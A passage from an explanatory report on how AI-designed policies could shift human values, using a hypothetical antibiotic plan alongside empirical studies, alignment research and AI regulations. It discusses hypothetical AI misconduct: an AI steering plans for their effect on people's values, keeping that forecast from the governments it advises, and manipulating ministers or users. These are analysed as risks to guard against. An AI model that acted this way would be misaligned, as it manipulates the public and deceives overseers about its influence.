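A plan can also change someone's legal or economic position, which may then change their outlook without anyone teaching them anything. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, found an unusually clean example on the outskirts of Buenos Aires.

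In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland that they believed belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. The provincial government passed a law to buy the land and give it to the families. Eight owners accepted the compensation. The other five went to court, and four of those cases were still unresolved when the researchers wrote. Some families therefore received legal titles while others nearby did not, for reasons that had nothing to do with the families. The two groups had been similar in age, education and parents' background.

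The researchers surveyed the neighbourhood in 2003 and focused on 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They also asked a sample of people from across Buenos Aires the same questions.

| Share who said that... | Families without titles | Families with titles | Buenos Aires sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
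| Other people can be trusted | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

Di Tella and colleagues found evidence that titles affected the first three answers but not the fourth. The effect was about as large after they adjusted for income, education and house size. Families who got their titles around 1990 gave much the same answers as those who got them in 1997 or 1998, which suggests most of the change happened within about five years.

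The researchers combined the answers into an index of pro-market beliefs, and families with titles scored about 25 percent higher than those without. *The Formation of Beliefs*, the version they later published, puts the difference at 20 percent.

This is good evidence that a plan can change people's outlook when nobody sets out to persuade them. But Di Tella and colleagues distinguish beliefs about how the world works from values about how it should work, and their results concern beliefs. The answers about money and happiness come closest to a value. Nobody had asked the families these questions in 1981, so the study can't show which group's beliefs changed. Titles may have brought their owners' beliefs closer to those of other people in Buenos Aires, or twenty years of insecurity may have moved the beliefs of the families without titles further away.

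The certificates in the antibiotic plan could have a similar effect. A farmer who qualified for the export price might come to believe that careful farmers prosper and that those who still medicate healthy pigs are cutting corners.

Opponents could try to undo such a change by persuasion. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* compares how first-hand experience and propaganda affected views of a privatised water company. People who had seen the company's investments at first hand rated its privatisation 0.8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Exposure to government propaganda against privatisation almost cancelled this out, but the propaganda seemed to have less effect where the company had invested. Farmers who had spent five good years working with a vet might likewise be harder to turn against the plan than those who had only heard about it.

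### Growing up under a system

The division of Germany shows how a much larger and longer change can affect values. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared people who had lived in East Germany before reunification in 1990 with people who had lived in the West, using about 18,400 survey responses from 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care.

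East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even compared with West Germans of similar age, income and education. In 1997 the gap was between 15 and 18 percentage points, depending on the group that needed support. It was widest among older people, who had lived under Communism the longest.

Migration could explain some of the difference between East and West Germans. About 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to go. If migration were the whole explanation, those who stayed should have kept their views after 1990, but many moved towards Western opinion. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to individuals changing their minds and the rest to younger generations replacing older ones. They estimated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to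 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate.

On average, the views of individual East and West Germans came no closer between 2002 and 2017. At the new rate, the gap in support for sick people would take almost another century to close. Germans born in the 1990s to parents from the East were also more likely to favour a strong role for the state in supporting families and old people, although they had never lived under Communism. Being born in the eastern states made no detectable difference by itself.

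Parents can therefore slow a change in values and make it last. Under the antibiotic plan, a farmer's daughter might never see medicated feed but hear her parents say for years that the ban nearly ruined the family. If she accepted the new standard anyway, she might pass it on to children who didn't know it began with an AI's plan.

The German case is the strongest evidence among these studies of a lasting change, because the attitudes covered several kinds of need and lasted after the system that produced them ended. It is weaker evidence that the change required no persuasion, because the East German state controlled schools and television and taught Communist ideology. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found signs that both this teaching and familiarity with a powerful state had an effect.

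They also began with two opposite predictions. Decades under an intrusive state might have turned people against it, or made them feel that they couldn't do without it. The data clearly favoured the second, but that would have been hard to predict with confidence in 1949. Planners can now learn from the German results, so they might be able to foresee a similar change today.

### Small plans, reversible plans and rejected plans

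Carrying out some plans would not inevitably change anyone's values. Suppose a company adds one more strain to a pig vaccine that 1,000 farmers already use. The farmers do exactly what they did before, meat costs the same, and hardly anyone hears about it. If each farmer's values had a one-in-a-million chance of changing, the chance that anybody's values changed would be only about 0.1 percent.

Keeping a plan small protects people's values more than making it reversible does. Governments can repeal a rule without restoring the attitudes people had before it. The parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, and East and West Germans still disagreed 27 years after reunification. A one-year trial of the antibiotic plan in three countries would probably have a much smaller lasting effect on people's values, but it might still have some.

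Values also change when people reject a plan. If antibiotic resistance kept rising for twenty years, routine surgery would become more dangerous. People might grow angrier at farmers, or more willing to shut out travellers who could be carrying an infection. Even though West Germans kept their political system after reunification, they too became more favourable to state support between 1997 and 2017. An AI would therefore be misleading governments if it told them that refusing its plan would leave their citizens' values unchanged. The useful comparison is between the values people would have with the plan and without it.

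That comparison may get harder over time. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a short forum post, argues that AIs will inevitably influence the values of people who share a society with them, and that it will become increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. For a single antibiotic plan, researchers could compare countries that joined with similar ones that didn't. After fifty years of AI advice on everything from schools to taxes, they might have no unaffected group left to study. This would also weaken the safeguard that Farquhar and colleagues propose, which relies on a similar comparison.

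The same post warns that a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction, typically diverges in a space with many dimensions. On a grid with one or two dimensions, the path is certain to return to its starting point eventually. The probability falls to about 34 percent in three dimensions and about 6 percent in ten. People's values can vary in far more than ten ways, so if many AI plans each pushed those values in an unrelated direction, the values probably wouldn't drift back by chance.

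Values may not change at random, though. Human biology stays much the same from one generation to the next, and people adjust their values when their circumstances change back, as East Germans partly did. These influences could keep values within a range, even if nobody could predict where in that range they would end up.

### How a well-meaning AI could corrupt values

Most of these mechanisms would still operate if governments wrote the plans themselves. Dai, who had also warned that good habits of reasoning might decay without competition, thinks AIs could make the problem much worse even if they sincerely tried to help.

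A machine learning system that recognises ordinary photographs may fail on images unlike those in its training data, and an attacker can design an image that fools it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People may judge familiar situations sensibly but give nearly random answers about very unfamiliar ones.

A helpful AI could put people in unfamiliar situations very quickly. It could give them so much power that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them pleasures much harder to resist than social media. Even an honest search for what people would like best could find something that exploits a flaw in their judgement. This resembles the search that finds siren worlds, except that here the AI is trying to serve people's real interests.

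Suppose an AI ended the need for farm antibiotics by designing pigs that never fell ill and seemed to feel nothing. People formed their views on animal welfare around animals that can suffer, so it is unclear how those views apply to these pigs. Voters might decide that anything done to these pigs is acceptable. If that attitude spread to ordinary pigs, the AI would have damaged people's concern for animal welfare without meaning to.

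Dai accepts that technology would create some of these problems without AI, but worries that AI will speed up new technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it safely. Dai says that such an AI could push the world in a bad direction compared with having no AI, and still be better than having only AIs with bad goals.

One objection is that values can't be mistaken in this way, because they are the standard by which people judge mistakes. Someone who faces a completely alien choice might also be indifferent, so there would be no random answer to worry about. Dai replies that some values still seem more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can defend with good reasons, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A snap verdict on painless pigs may be closer to the cosmic ray case. This explains why people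 might not want an AI to treat their every reaction as a guide to what they value, though it doesn't provide a test for which values are arbitrary.

A second objection is that people can reason. They can notice that a situation is strange and refuse to trust their first reaction, and careful reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. But a commenter on Dai's post thought reflection was the danger and instinct protected against it. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that a whole class of people must die, yet still feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

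Each faculty has sometimes corrected the other, which is a reason to keep both. Dai agrees that they can check each other, but points out that they can also fail together, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. A check that usually works against human manipulators might fail against a much more powerful search.

The most reassuring reply is that a well-aligned AI would know that people don't want it to corrupt their values. If a forum contributor could foresee the danger, a far more intelligent system should too. Dai answers that some people don't care about this risk, so an AI that shared their priorities wouldn't guard against it. Even a careful AI would face many choices it couldn't make without asking people, and asking might influence them. It would then have to accept some risk of changing their values or settle for much less useful plans. This tradeoff seems real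 for something like the painless pigs, but less so for vets and vaccines, which farmers already understand.

Another commenter argued that either people can never recognise situations in which their values go wrong, and the problem has no solution, or they can, and an AI that models them accurately will recognise those situations too. The commenter overlooks timing. People with an addiction often do recognise it, but only after losing several years to it. An AI would have to predict that recognition before the harm occurred.

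### When foresight becomes choice

Better foresight would help an AI avoid accidental harm, but it would also give the AI more control over people's values. Suppose 1,000 versions of the antibiotic plan would work equally well against resistance but differ in one side effect, the share of people who come to believe that intensive farming is wrong. This effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

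An AI that can't predict the side effect will, on average, pick a version with an average effect. If it can predict the effect and wants it to be large, it can choose the version with the highest forecast. The expected result is then above average by:

*r* × 3.24 × 5 percentage points

Here *r* is the correlation between the AI's forecasts and actual outcomes, and 3.24 is again how many standard deviations the best of 1,000 is above the average.

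| Accuracy of the forecasts (*r*) | Extra change in public opinion from the AI's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 0.3 | 4.9 points |
| 0.6 | 9.7 points |
| 1 | 16.2 points |

Even fairly poor forecasts would give the AI some influence, though the figures in the table are invented. The effects of conversations with an AI mostly faded within months, but a plan affects people for as long as they live under it, so its influence may not fade in the same way.

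An AI could end up choosing people's values even if it didn't care about those values. Suppose it wants a plan that will last twenty years, and it is comparing a fee on antibiotics with a scheme in which vets train farmers. It gives the fee a 70 percent chance of adoption and the vet scheme 65 percent. It predicts that farmers will come to see the fee as permission to use the drugs, while those who work with vets will come to see dosing healthy animals as bad farming. It therefore gives the fee a 60 percent chance of lasting and the vet scheme 80 percent.

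The overall chance of success is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 for the fee and 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 for the vet scheme, so the AI recommends the vet scheme.

Now suppose that neither plan affected farmers' values, so each had a 70 percent chance of lasting. The fee would succeed with probability 0.49 and the vet scheme with probability 0.455, so the AI would recommend the fee. Its actual recommendation therefore depends on the change in farmers' values. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the AI has an instrumental incentive to control those values, even though its only goal is to reduce infections and it never tries to persuade any farmers.

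A short deadline, like those in davidad's scheme, would remove much of this incentive. The governments would still get any change in values that came with the plan, but the AI would have had no reason to look for it.

An AI could also foresee a change in values without choosing it. If farmers' new values had no effect on whether the plan lasted, an AI that cared only about infections would rank the plans the same way with or without its forecast. But if it kept the forecast to itself, the governments would be agreeing to a rule about antibiotics without knowing that it would probably change what their citizens thought of farming.

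Telling the AI to choose the plan that changes values least wouldn't make it neutral either. It would favour the values people already hold, including any they would be glad to lose. If the AI published a forecast of how each plan would change values, governments could choose for themselves, but they would need a way to decide which changes to accept.

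## Which changes of values people could accept

Suppose the AI publishes its forecast that, under the vet scheme, most farmers will come to see dosing healthy animals as bad farming. Governments might ask farmers whether they accept that change, but the answer would depend on when they asked. A farmer who sees nothing wrong with medicated feed in 2027 may resent a scheme that will make using it shameful, but may be grateful for the scheme by 2047.

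### Approval that comes only afterwards

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes an imaginary driver, Jonathan, who likes to phone friends and do business on his way to work. Vivid warnings make him stop. He is glad he stopped, and can't imagine why anyone would talk on the phone while driving.

Sunstein uses the case to examine a rule that he and the economist Richard Thaler proposed for nudges, policies that steer people's choices without removing any options. The rule is that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. Jonathan would have rejected the warnings beforehand but approves of them now, so the rule cannot be applied until someone decides which judgement counts.

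Jonathan may only have corrected a belief about how dangerous phones are. If so, we could ask what he would have chosen if he had known the risk all along. That test doesn't work for a farmer who already knew every relevant fact in 2027 and has since adopted a different standard.

Another of Sunstein's cases is harder. Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't switch. If her default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Whoever sets the default can expect her approval either way. Farmers might also come to approve of whichever antibiotic plan their government adopted, in which case their later approval would be no reason to choose one plan over another.

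Sunstein thinks the rule is still useful because it excludes plans that people dislike even afterwards. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He admits that later approval isn't entirely comforting if the planner produced it, and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

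Measures of welfare would settle some questions about the farmers, such as whether they earn more or fall ill less often, but not how much they should mind pigs being crowded, because the farmers would answer that differently before and after their values changed.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem with life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and can change their core preferences. Twenty years of farming under new rules is a milder case, but a farmer can't try it in advance either.

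### Whether the person steers the change

Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, asks how a change of values came about, which avoids having to choose between the person before the change and the person after it. In her series of forum posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that developers must build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

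In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) distinguishes three kinds of value change: replacing a value, adding a new one, and refining an old one. Someone who took honesty to mean never saying false things refines that value when they decide it also rules out misleading people without lying. For any of these to count as a real change, the person must have been able to develop differently. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace.

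Her main argument for malleability is that human minds are limited and people keep encountering things they have never considered. For example, someone who encounters a pig that can't suffer and forms a standard for treating it has acquired a new value.

A common objection is that only superficial values change. For example, someone who wants a yellow box because they believe it contains chocolates will lose interest on learning that it's empty, but they will still like chocolate. Ammann can accept that deep values change less often than shallow ones, because her premise fails only if the deepest values never change. One commenter on her posts took roughly that view, arguing that people's ultimate values are by definition the ones they wouldn't want to lose, and that everything else is a means to them. But the commenter also conceded that real people are confused about which of their values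 are ultimate, so an AI asked to protect only those values would have no reliable list of them.

Ammann draws a test for legitimate value change from two imaginary people. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it too, after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. The result is the same for both, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in the process. For Ammann, the main difference is that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

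In this report, a *legitimate value change* comes about through a process the person can understand, contest and steer. Legitimacy is a matter of degree. For example, Ammann's third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about it. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company designed the system to make money, but Finley could still have stopped watching.

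The vet scheme would give some people more control than others. A farmer who joins a voluntary certificate programme, learns from the vet and can leave next year is in a similar position to Daniel. A farmer under a compulsory ban can't opt out, but can vote, campaign and take the government to court. A child who grows up on that farm never faces a choice about it. Ammann borrowed the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it applies to institutions' procedures, so collective control could plausibly make up for some of the control that individuals lack. It wouldn't make up for all of it, because a farmer may lose every vote.

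One commenter tested the account by pointing out that cults keep very few of their recruits, and that people take on the values of new social groups all the time, at first only outwardly and later sincerely. If those ordinary changes are acceptable, steering can't require much deliberate planning.

The same commenter tried to draw the line at interference with the brain. An iron bar through the skull or a dose of heroin seems clearly illegitimate, but antidepressants also act on the brain and can change what people value. Perhaps it matters that patients take them voluntarily, though a patient might do so without knowing that the drug could cause psychosis. Even informed consent may not be enough. Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. After taking one, he is slightly more willing to take the next, and he could end up a killer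 through a series of free and informed choices.

A long treaty like the antibiotic plan has a similar structure. Each stage could change voters a little, and the changed voters would decide on the next stage. Governments could fix the conditions for later stages at the start, as Gandhi might sign a contract to restrain his future self, but that would weaken another protection, later voters' power to steer the plan. It therefore seems reasonable to fix only a few conditions in advance, such as an independent review before any stage that would be hard to reverse.

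Another commenter thought that a change could be acceptable even if nobody could stop it halfway, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to pause. To the commenter, being unable to turn back seemed unimportant if the person wants to cross now and a wiser, better-informed version of that person would agree. Ammann found this appealing but replied that we don't know what the wiser version would want, or whether there is only one such version. She accepts that her own standard has a drawback, since it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful.

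Another comment questioned whether people's present values are a sound starting point. Ambitious leaders have long stirred up nationalism, and employers may have taught people to value professional success for its own sake. If present values partly come from illegitimate influence, preserving them is not a neutral policy. Ammann agreed that no one can judge these questions from outside history.

### Pushing values and freezing them

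The first of Ammann's two risks is that an AI changes people's values illegitimately. A company that runs a recommendation system can make its predictions more accurate, but it also has some power to change what its users do so that the predictions come true. Ammann worries that this tends to simplify people. For example, an AI assistant might raise its success rate by suggesting a burger and fries until its user no longer wanted to try anything else.

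A researcher who commented on this thought Ammann had overstated the tendency. Most recommendation systems choose the item most likely to get an immediate click, and don't plan around their users' future. They may make tastes more alike by accident, and clickbait can make people less predictable. Ammann accepted the distinction, but said that an economy run largely by AI could push values in one direction even if no single system planned to.

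The opposite risk is that AI stops people from changing their values when they have good reason to. Ammann bases this on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which a precise measure of something replaces the richer value behind it. School grades, for example, draw attention to what they can measure, so students and teachers may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom and lose the experiences that could have shown them what the grades leave out. An AI that sorts job applications by a company's existing criteria does something similar, because a human recruiter might have met an unusual candidate and realised the criteria were too narrow.

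If the antibiotic plan scores farms by the number of doses per animal, farms might reach the target while keeping pigs as crowded as before. Inspectors who check only the doses might never ask about the crowding, though some of them would otherwise have come to care about it. The plan would then have prevented a change in their values that they might have welcomed, even though nobody persuaded them of anything and their values look stable.

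Ammann thinks it is harmful to close off changes in people's values, because people have often been wrong about morality and need room to change their minds. She takes this argument from John Stuart Mill. It is another reason not to simply tell an AI to change values as little as possible.

### Which version of a person an AI should obey

A better formula for what the AI should maximise may not avoid these judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight such formulas and found problems with all of them.

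Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model of decision-making in which an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, *s*, takes an action, *a*, and receives a reward set by one fixed function. They add the person's *cognitive state*, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change *θ* as well as *s*, and each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ. They call this model a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

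In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Ordinary Bob scores each round of being left alone at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Bob starts out ordinary, and the AI interacts with him for ten rounds.

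| Whose judgement counts | Always show conspiracy theories | Always leave Bob alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | 800 | 100 | Shows them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 | Shows them |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | −1,000 | 100 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob in each round, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Ruled out | 100 | Leaves him alone |
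| Bob now, looking only one round ahead | −100 | 10 | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob that the developers choose | −1,000 or 1,000 | 100 or −1,000 | Depends on their choice |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as with no AI | Ruled out | Permitted | Leaves him alone |

The first formula is Σ *R*_θₜ, where *θₜ* is Bob's cognitive state in round *t*. Ordinary Bob loses 100 once, and the converted Bob then gains 100 in each of the other nine rounds. The second formula scores every round using Bob's final cognitive state, so converting him raises the total even if there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues note that training on human ratings resembles the second formula, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them.

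Judging by Bob's starting values seems safer, but the result depends on who he was at the start. If he already believes in conspiracies when the AI meets him, it will keep him that way, and if he somehow stops believing in them, it will lead him back. The formula that looks one round ahead has the same flaw.

An AI that ignores its effect on a person's later values can also hurt that person later. For example, a man named Derek might want above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves Derek's starting values would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. An AI that serves the values he would have had without it would do the same, since he would have kept the ambition.

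For Bob, most of the cautious formulas give the answer that most people would want. Carroll and colleagues then describe a different case with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energetic she is glad of them and wants them in future, even for times when she is tired. Many people think the AI should nudge Diana, but every formula that protects Bob also stops the AI from nudging her, because the two cases are mathematically identical. To treat them differently, someone has to judge which influence is good or record more about each case than its rewards.

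Carroll and colleagues' own formula, the last in the table, does better when the person's possible selves partly agree. The invented scores below compare two versions of the antibiotic plan with no plan, which scores 0.

| Plan | Farmer with today's values | Farmer with the values the plan produces |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | −3 | 6 |
| Vets and vaccines first | 2 | 5 |

Judging plans by the farmer's final values favours the ban, which today's farmer would reject. The last formula rules out the ban but allows the vet scheme, because both versions of the farmer prefer the scheme to no plan. This is a good reason to look first for plans that people would endorse both before and after their values change.

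Such plans may be rare. If the scheme could also turn the farmer into someone who resents inspectors and scores it at −1, the formula would rule it out, and the AI would have to do nothing. A plan for 90 countries affects millions of farmers, and at least one of them could probably come to resent inspectors that much. Carroll and colleagues accept that their formula often leads to inaction. They see a hard choice between that much caution and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable, though they point out that people help one another reasonably well without having solved the problem.

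### Five safeguards, tried on the antibiotic plan

At a workshop in January 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed governing changes in preferences directly. Under their proposal, an AI would still try to improve people's wellbeing, but only by methods that satisfy five constraints. They don't claim these are the only correct constraints.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict among the four layers of a person's preferences, from immediate wants to abstract values. A farmer who takes pride in healthy animals but needs cheap drugs to stay in business has such a conflict, and affordable vets would reduce it. But the conflict could also shrink if the farmer stopped caring about the animals. Both changes would count as improvements, because the constraint measures only conflict.

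*Reflective endorsement* requires that when people look back at the end, they don't reject what happened. This again judges the change by people's final values, so it has the same weakness. An AI that persuaded farmers to love the ban would easily meet this requirement.

*Bounded influence* is meant to catch that case. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time:

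Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far they have moved from their starting point. Suppose farmers' disapproval of medicated feed is measured on a 100-point scale and δ is 5. A plan that raises disapproval by one point a year breaks the limit in the sixth year, while one that raises it by five points overnight and then stops never does. To limit speed, δ would have to apply to the change in preferences from one period to the next.

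The formula also compares averages. If a plan is equally likely to raise a farmer's disapproval by 20 points or lower it by 20, the expected change is zero, so the plan counts as having no influence under the constraint. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

The baseline matters just as much. The AI's plan might change farmers a great deal compared with no restrictions on antibiotics, but hardly at all compared with a ban that governments would have written anyway. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and that "no intervention" is a bad one where existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

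*Epistemic integrity* forbids an AI to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. The AI could not let ministers treat the forecast savings from a phase-out as certain. It could show voters film from a typical pig shed, however much that changed their values, but not film from an unusually crowded one if it led them to think that most sheds look like that. Epistemic integrity is the easiest of the five to apply because there is evidence to check, though Kanwal and Tran warn that the evidence is sometimes weak.

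The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires the AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. It comes without a formula. For the antibiotic plan, it would favour review dates, a right to withdraw, and training so that farmers can still recognise a sick animal without help. But rising resistance also removes options, because a drug that has stopped working may not become effective again quickly. A government that refused the plan in order to preserve its freedom could therefore end up with fewer choices than one that accepted it.

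The constraints catch different faults, so they are stronger together. An AI that changed farmers' values suddenly and by deception would probably violate at least two. But someone still has to set the tolerances, choose the baseline and estimate preferences that nobody can observe directly. If the AI's developer does all of that, the farmers have little control over the process, even if the AI satisfies every constraint. Ammann's test therefore applies to the people who write the safeguards as well as to the AI.

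### What laws and company rules forbid

Existing rules mostly concern manipulation, and few address values. The most important law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with a condition of significant harm.

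The ban can apply whether the distortion is a system's objective or only its effect, so it could cover some systems that became manipulative because they were selected for winning approval. But the harm condition excludes many cases. Sending each minister a tailored set of true stories might count as a manipulative technique, but significant harm would be hard to show if the resulting plan saved lives.

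A change that follows from carrying out the plan is even less like what Article 5 bans. When a vet's monthly visits slowly change a farmer's idea of good farming, no AI system is using a technique on the farmer. The farmer can still make informed decisions and may well be better off. He or she has no grounds for complaint under Article 5, even if the AI recommended the vet scheme because it would change farmers' values.

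Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules go further in some respects, since they don't depend on proof of significant harm. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, likewise rules out using them to manipulate people on a large scale or to undermine their autonomy.

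Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion that April from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to its other policies.

These documents cover what a model says to people, or what others do with it, so they fit the pig film and the tailored stories much better than a farmer who never talks to the AI. Anthropic's disclosure test comes closest to covering that farmer. An AI that preferred the vet scheme partly for its effect on farmers' values, and hid this from the governments it advised, would fail the test. If it told the governments, the test would not stop them from adopting the scheme or require them to ask the farmers first.

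So the decision would fall to ordinary politics. Parliaments can debate the forecast change in values along with the cost of the vets, and voters who dislike what the scheme is doing to farming can elect a government that will repeal it. That gives farmers some power to steer the change, but less as more voters grow up under the scheme.
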